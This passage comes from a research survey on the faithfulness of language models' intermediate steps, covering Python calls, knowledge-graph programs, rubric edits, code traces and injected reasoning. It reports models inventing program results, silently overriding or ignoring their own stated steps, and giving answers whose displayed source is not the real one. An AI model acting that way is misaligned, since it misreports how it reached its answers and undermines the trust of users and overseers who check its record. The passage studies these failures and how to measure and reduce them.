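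In the first stage of training, the model learned from records full of code to write a program, then a result, then a conclusion, and it kept to that pattern when nothing could run the program. Without Python, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1% after this training, and 44% of its attempts ran out of space. Mixing records without code into the training raised accuracy to 49.0%. These figures don't show how often the model invented results, and a single case from the middle of training can't show how often finished models do.

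In both cases the program is real but its result isn't, so the only reliable evidence of a run is a log that the interpreter's software keeps separately from the model's text. Ignored results don't undermine the record in this way, because the result is still real. In the problem about the curve, anyone could find the 17 in the record.

### Two sources for one answer

*KG2Code* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose design includes predicted results. The system uses programs to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that link pairs of things, such as a film and its screenwriter. Software retrieves the relevant facts and writes them as Python code. The model then adds a function that searches these facts, with comments between the lines.

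In one of their examples, the question is how many screenwriters of the film *Two Mafiosi Against Goldfinger* died in Rome. The model writes a loop that finds the screenwriters, followed by a comment with their names, Dino Verde and Sandro Continenza. It then writes a second loop that picks out those who died in Rome, followed by a comment with both names again. The last comment gives the number as 2. The model writes all of this before Python runs any of the code, so the comments are simulated execution, meaning the model's predictions of what the code will return.

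If the function runs, the system reports what it returns, which Wu and colleagues call a hard answer. Otherwise, the system reads the answer from the last comment, which they call a soft answer. The table compares the two sources on two question sets, WikiWebQuestions and LC-QuAD 2.0, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B they trained for the purpose. F1 measures how correct and complete the answers are, and 100 is perfect.

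| Source of the answer | WikiWebQuestions: no answer | WikiWebQuestions: F1 | LC-QuAD 2.0: no answer | LC-QuAD 2.0: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code only | 10.3% | 73.8 | 17.6% | 68.6 |
| Reading the comment only | 1.8% | 75.3 | 2.4% | 76.1 |
| Code if it runs, otherwise the comment | 1.5% | 78.3 | 1.7% | 79.3 |

Comments alone did better than code alone, mainly because the code more often produced no answer. When the code ran, its answers were substantially better than the comments, and it was less likely to omit some of the names when an answer had several. The comments were good predictions partly because the model had been trained to make them. Wu and colleagues kept only training examples in which the code's result and the last comment were both correct.

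The argument for faithfulness by construction applies only to the hard answers, because Python returned only those. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the soft answers have weaker guarantees. The comments reduced the share of questions without an answer by about 9 percentage points on the first set and 16 on the second, so at least those shares of questions got their answers from comments. A user who saw one of those answers next to the program would naturally assume that the program had returned it.

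This is easier to fix than a model that ignores Python. A fixed rule in the software chooses the source, so the system could label every answer with the source it used.

### When overruling the program is right

Programs are often wrong. This is the main reason not to return to PAL's design, even though all these problems begin when the system stops reporting the program's result. When Xu and colleagues set their threshold so low that the model was always told to accept Python's result, accuracy fell significantly. A model that reads the result can also reject an absurd one, such as the negative number of bumper cars that PAL would return.

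Researchers also worry about models that follow tools too readily. *From Proof to Program* described models that use a search in place of a proof. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) includes an instruction for models with access to Python to compare its result with what they already know, the task's constraints, and anything they can derive independently, and then to base their answer on that comparison. This is sensible advice for accuracy, and it is designed to make Python's result one consideration among several.

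An override can therefore be right or wrong, but for someone who relies on the record as an explanation, it matters more whether the model discloses it. Suppose a model answers Olivia's question after running one program, in one of these five ways:

| Python's result | Final answer | What the model writes in between | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Nothing | The answer matches the program |
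| 38 | 8 | The program added the cost and should have subtracted it | The program is wrong and isn't the source of the answer |
| 38 | 8 | Nothing | The answer is right, but its source is unknown |
| 8 | 20 | Olivia bought only one bagel, so the program is wrong | The answer rests on a misreading, which the reader can correct |
| 8 | 20 | Nothing | The answer is wrong, and the program doesn't show why |

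In the second and fourth rows, the model discloses the override. The reason it gives is ordinary written reasoning and may not be the real one, but the reader knows not to treat the program as the explanation and has a specific claim to check. After a silent override, the reader has a program that produces a different number from the model's answer. This is worse if the system shows only the program and the final answer, because the reader would have to run the program to discover that they disagree.

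If a result seems wrong, the model can also correct the program and run it again. For Olivia's question, it would change the plus sign to a minus sign, and Python would return 8. The final program then accounts for the answer, and the record shows what changed. This is probably the best kind of override, but a model that had already reached 20 in its reasoning could keep rewriting the program until Python returned 20. The last version would look like a genuine calculation, so the reader needs to see the discarded versions too.

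Software can catch many silent overrides by comparing the final answer with the last result that Python returned and flagging any difference. This check takes very little computation and doesn't depend on the model's own description of what it did. It works best when the answer is a single number from a single program. With 29 runs, the relevant result may not be the last one, and for some questions Python's output is only a step towards the answer.

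The model that answered 75 to the problem about patterns would also have passed this comparison, because its program returned 75 too. A mismatch proves that the answer didn't simply come from the program, but a match is much weaker evidence that it did, because the model may have had the answer before it wrote any code.

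## Experiments that edit the intermediate steps and watch the answer

A program's result can match the model's answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the program. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the intermediate step, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes as the new step requires. Lanham and colleagues used interventions on written reasoning in 2023. Unlike a change to a sum, checklist or program, a change to most sentences of ordinary reasoning doesn't determine exactly what the new answer should be.

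### Two definitions in a very small model

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* shows the difference between agreement and dependence in a setting simple enough to check by hand. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on chains with a problem, one intermediate step and a solution. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around like the hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. A correct chain looks like this:

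2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The study gives two definitions of faithful reasoning. Under the consistency definition, a network reasons faithfully if its step and its solution match the correct chain for every problem. The causal definition depends on how the network answers after its step is edited. If someone changes the 18 to 30, the step implies 30 − 19 = 11. A network that works from the step will then answer 11, whatever the original problem was, while one that works directly from the problem (the skip-step reasoning described earlier) will still answer 96. Both networks answer 96 before the edit, so nobody could tell them apart by checking unedited chains.

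The consistency definition also makes correctness part of faithfulness, although Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep the two separate. If a network writes 17 − 19 by mistake and correctly works out 95 from it, the definition counts the chain as unfaithful, even though the answer came from that step. The study's full causal definition requires correct steps too, but the researchers also measured separately how much the answer depended on the step, by putting a random number into the step and counting how often the network's most probable answer stayed the same.

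When the training chains contained no errors, a network could fit the data perfectly by computing the answer from either the step or the problem. The networks learned to use the step. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the step needs one operation and the problem needs two. They then added random errors to the steps in the training data. The networks kept using the step while errors were rare, but switched quite suddenly to the problem above a certain error rate. That rate was higher for problems that needed three operations.

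A network's method could also change during training. In one run, 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contained errors. At first, the network relied on the step. Later, whenever the problem and the step disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 possible answers. By the end, it mostly ignored the step. These networks had only three layers and learned one kind of sum, so the error rates don't apply to large language models. But a network can learn to write a correct step and then not use it.

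A Python interpreter meets the causal requirement without any training, because it never sees the question.

### A rubric that implies one grade

A larger test of this kind, published in March 2026, examined 12 open language models that filled in a rubric, a checklist or a query before giving a decision. Developers like this arrangement because they expect they can inspect what the model wrote and correct it to change the decision.

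Suppose a rubric has four items worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. A model reads a student's answer, marks items 1, 2 and 4 as true, and gives a grade of 6, the correct total (3 + 2 + 1). A researcher then changes item 2 to false and has the model give the grade again. The correct total is now 4 (3 + 1). If the model still gives 6, it has not followed the rubric, and its first grade alone would not have shown this.

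The researchers chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer:

| Task | What the model writes first | What the answer should be |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | A checklist of true and false items | The number of true items |
| Checking factual claims (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the claim | "Supported" or "refuted", according to the checklist |
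| Checking claims about tables (TabFact) | A query in a small formal language | The result of running the query |
| Predicting what code returns (CRUXEval) | A trace, listing the variables' values line by line | The value that follows from the trace |

The researchers changed part of the model's structure if it was correct and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. They then put the new structure into the model's output, as if the model had written it, and had the model continue with only the final answer.

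Let M be the structure that the model wrote, A its answer, M* the edited structure, and A* the answer after the edit. If calc is the fixed rule, the two scores and the gap between them are

self-consistency = share of cases where A = calc(M)

strong score = share of cases where A = calc(M) and also A* = calc(M*)

gap = self-consistency − strong score

The gap is therefore the share of cases in which the model's answer matched its own structure but not the edited one. The rubric example counts towards self-consistency because of the model's first grade, but not towards the strong score because of its second.

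### How often the models followed the edits

On three of the four tasks, the average gap was about 18 to 24 points. It was smaller for claims about tables, partly because the models' answers often didn't match even their own queries. Qwen-3 8B, for example, had a self-consistency score of 0.28 on that task and a strong score of 0.19. The next table gives both scores for four sizes of Qwen model on the other tasks, with self-consistency first.

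| Model | Chemistry grades | Factual claims | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44, 0.17 | 0.77, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.13 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.84, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.16 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.72, 0.31 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 |

On code traces, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases but met both conditions in only 15%. It would have seemed the most faithful of the four models on this task to someone who saw only unedited output.

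The researchers also found that a false edit to a correct structure could disrupt a model's answer more easily than a correct structure could repair a wrong answer. This is a problem for people who want to inspect a structure and fix its mistakes, because the main reason to have an editable structure is to repair the answer.

However, part of the gap comes from unreliability rather than from ignoring structures. The strong score requires two successes, so it can't be higher than self-consistency, and any unreliability lowers it. If a model always works from the checklist but randomly miscounts one time in five, its self-consistency is 0.80 and its strong score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, a gap of 16 points.

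This matters most for the chemistry grades. Averaged over the 12 models, grades agreed with the checklist in 63% of cases before an edit and 58% after it. That 5-point drop is much smaller than the 18-point gap would suggest, so many of the failures on this task were probably ordinary miscounting. In one of the researchers' own examples, Qwen-3 8B marked four of eight items as true but gave a grade of 6. The accompanying explanation says the checklist supports a 6, which also seems to be a miscount.

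On factual claims, agreement fell from 70% to 55% after the edits, a drop that is harder to attribute to miscounting. On code traces, miscounting can't explain the result for Qwen3-235B, the largest model. If it had followed edited traces as reliably as its own, with independent errors, its strong score would have been about 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55, but it was 0.15.

One of the code examples shows what a model might be doing:

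```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The question is what f(3) returns. The model's trace correctly gives y = 4, and the model answers 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, which implies an answer of 14. If the model still answers 8, it probably computed that from the function, which is still in the prompt.

### Telling the models to follow the edits

Answering 8 may not be a mistake, because the function returns 8 and the ordinary instructions don't mention that anyone might alter the trace. A person who saw y = 7 in the trace might assume it was a typing error. The researchers therefore tried two stronger sets of instructions. One said that someone might have changed the structure and that the structure took priority over the original question. The other told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even if it contradicted common sense.

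Neither had a reliable effect. On the chemistry grades, the strongest wording raised Qwen-3 8B's strong score from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.27 to 0.17. Averaged over all 12 models, it raised the strong score by about 3 points on chemistry grades and 6 on factual claims. The models differed widely on factual claims. Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and its accuracy dropped from 40% to almost nothing. Something other than a judgement about which source to trust must have gone wrong with Qwen3-235B.

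These results suggest that a lack of warning about the edits doesn't fully explain why the models ignored them. If it did, a clear instruction should have helped nearly all of the models.

### Training models to follow edited steps

The researchers had more success with preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable. Each prompt contained an edited structure. The preferred response gave the answer the edit implied, and the other kept the original answer. Both models they trained scored well, as the table shows. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

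| Task | Qwen-3 8B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Factual claims | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Claims about tables | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Code traces | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

The largest gain was Qwen's on chemistry grades. Llama's gain on code traces is uncertain because its score varied between runs by about 0.14, which is more than the gain.

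Qwen's result on factual claims is the strangest. After training meant to make it follow edits, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strong score fell slightly, so the gap between self-consistency and the strong score grew from 0.41 to 0.64. A user who made no edits would see the large improvements but not the fall in the strong score.

In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter (2025) also alters steps during training, changing operators in a model's reasoning, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, to make the answer depend more strongly on the steps. Akter reports a much better trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness on arithmetic, logic, multi-step questions and code, with 8.7% more training computation. Akter measures faithfulness by how sensitive the answer is to changes in logic, so the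 measure tests much the same behaviour that the training encourages.

*LIFT* (2025) replaces steps with false or unrelated facts and fine-tunes the model to depend more on its steps. It scores each step by how much the replacement lowers the probability of the model's original answer:

score = log p(answer | question, original steps) − log p(answer | question, altered steps)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. But this formula doesn't specify which answer should become more probable. For the edited rubric, a model that moved from 6 to 4 and one that moved from 6 to 1 could get the same score, though only the first added up the new marks correctly.

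A model whose answers follow every edit may still write unfaithful structures of its own. Suppose a model's grade for a student is fixed at 6 before it marks any items, and it then marks items as true until they add up to 6. Preference training could teach it to answer 4 when someone changes item 2. It would then pass both parts of the strong test, but its own marks would still be a justification for the grade rather than the source of it.

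### Giving the last step to a tool

The researchers also had the models pass their structures to a tool instead of working out the answer themselves. For a chemistry grade, the model filled in the checklist and then wrote a tool call containing the same true and false values. Ordinary software counted the true ones, and the researchers took its result as the model's answer. PAL and Faithful CoT divide the work the same way, with a program in place of the checklist.

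They tried this with eight models, and the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing the call. On chemistry grades, the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, and the smallest Llama model failed badly on code traces.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the small gaps that remained. When discussing tools, the researchers give Qwen-3 8B's original gap on factual claims as 0.63, but its scores in the main results imply 0.41. The reduction is large with either figure.

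With a tool, the software's result becomes the answer, so the model can't overrule it the way the models in Xu and colleagues' tests did. Both scores then check only whether the model copied its structure correctly into the call, so they don't prove that tools make models reason faithfully. In the rubric example, the model has to copy true, true, false, true before the edit and true, false, false, true after it. The software will return 6 and 4, respectively, regardless of why the model first marked item 2 as true.

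The accuracy results show how little the scores say about the structures themselves. These are averages over the 12 models:

| Task | Model gives the answer | Tool gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 28% | 29% |
| Factual claims | 59% | 50% |
| Claims about tables | 49% | 28% |
| Code traces | 40% | 30% |

Accuracy barely changed on one task and fell on the other three. Some of the loss must come from badly written calls, since Falcon-3 3B's accuracy on tables fell from 41% to 7%. Some may also come from wrong structures that would otherwise not have affected the models' answers. On factual claims, the 11 models tested both with and without a checklist averaged 61% with one and 82% without. A model that relied on its training instead of its checklist could well have been right more often.

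If someone edits a checklist and the model copies the edit, the tool's answer is therefore sure to change accordingly. As with the bagel program, this guarantee doesn't cover setup.

### Two explanations for ignored edits

The researchers offer two explanations for why the models ignored edits when they had no tool. The models may have tried to work from the structure and made a mistake, or they may have bypassed the structure and worked from the question. The researchers conclude that difficulty with the calculation accounts for much of the gap overall, but that bypassing the structure explains the results on code traces.

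The small gaps with a tool are consistent with both explanations. A tool would fix the first problem by doing the calculation for the model, and the second by taking its result from the structure. Better evidence comes from how the results without a tool changed with model size.

On chemistry grades, the gap for the Qwen models in the table fell from 0.27 at the smallest size to 0.13 at the largest. Larger models count better, so this fits the explanation that smaller ones had trouble with the calculation. On code traces, the gap rose from 0.13 to 0.59. A model with 235 billion parameters can surely double 7, so difficulty is a poor explanation for its failure to answer 14. But it can also work out the result of a short function without using the trace, which a weaker model can't do. Lanham and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that a larger model relied less on its written reasoning than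 a smaller one.

Neither explanation fully fits factual claims. The researchers suggest that a model tends not to change a verdict once it has one, even when the checklist supports the opposite one. This seems closer to bypass than to difficulty, because the calculation is easy and the model may have already learned the relevant facts.

### Models that reason before they answer

The March 2026 experiment used 12 open models with any reasoning mode switched off. After an edit, a model had to give the final answer immediately, so it couldn't point out that the altered checklist contradicted the student's answer, or recount the items before giving a total. A model with room to reason might have followed more edits, or rejected more of them and explained why.

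*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open models that do reason before answering. OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning for each of 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other subjects. The researchers put this reasoning at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used only cases in which the planted reasoning supported a different conclusion from the model's own.

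A model had to meet two conditions to count as faithful. First, its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion, both with and without the planted text, unless it identified a flaw and explained why it was changing course. Second, the planted text had to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer. Han and colleagues judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful, mostly because the conclusions didn't match. Models were least faithful in mathematics and code, and did better in law and paper review.

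So allowing a model to reason doesn't solve the problem, but this percentage isn't comparable with the gaps above, because the planted text only had to change the conclusion in some way, whereas a rubric implies a particular new grade. The second condition also penalizes good reasoning. If a model finds the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, it meets the first condition but fails the second, even though a user would probably be pleased with that response.

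Either experiment is hard to extend to closed commercial models. Han and colleagues explain that some providers use safeguards, such as signature checks, that make the reasoning hard to edit. When the researchers pasted the altered reasoning into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. In those cases, the response reflects how the model deals with users more than how it uses its own reasoning.

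### Whether editing the text measures the right thing

An edit can also change the answer because the model was copying it from the edited text. Worked solutions in GSM8K and similar datasets usually end with a line that states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, removed this line from solutions to GSM8K problems but kept all the reasoning. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, damage to the end of the solution then had about one-nineteenth of its former effect. Much of the apparent dependence on the last steps came from the model copying the stated answer.

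A checklist doesn't contain its total, so a model can't copy the grade from it. Copying can work in two of the other tasks. A query about a table had to end in "=True" or "=False", and the answer was also true or false, so a model could sometimes get the right answer by repeating that word. A code trace may already show the returned value if the function ends by returning a variable. Copying would make a model look more faithful than it is, so it can't explain the low scores on code traces.

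Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with changes inside the network. They gave small Qwen models lists of facts about invented names, and questions requiring two to six lookups. At each step, the model wrote the name it found. They then replaced the network's internal activity at that name with activity from a run in which the step had produced a different name. As with the rubric, they knew what the new final answer should be.

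The internal replacement changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases. Editing the written name and letting the model continue did so in 88.2%. The same internal replacement at random places produced the predicted name 11.3% of the time. Most of the written steps therefore affected the answer, but text editing suggested a stronger effect than the internal test did. The gap was largest, at 20 points, for questions with only two lookups.

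Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that scores from text edits are upper limits on how much a model depends on its steps. The model sees the edited step when it continues, so it may be reacting to the new text in a way it wouldn't have reacted to its own. But when they used the internal method on the original fact in the prompt, which the answer certainly depended on, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, so some of the 11-point difference may come from replacements that didn't fully work.

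In the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the internal test worked much less often on long chains, changing the answer as predicted in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. The results cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in the required format, which for this model was 120 of 250. So even when the model wrote out every step and answered correctly, many steps in the longest chains had no measurable effect on the answer.
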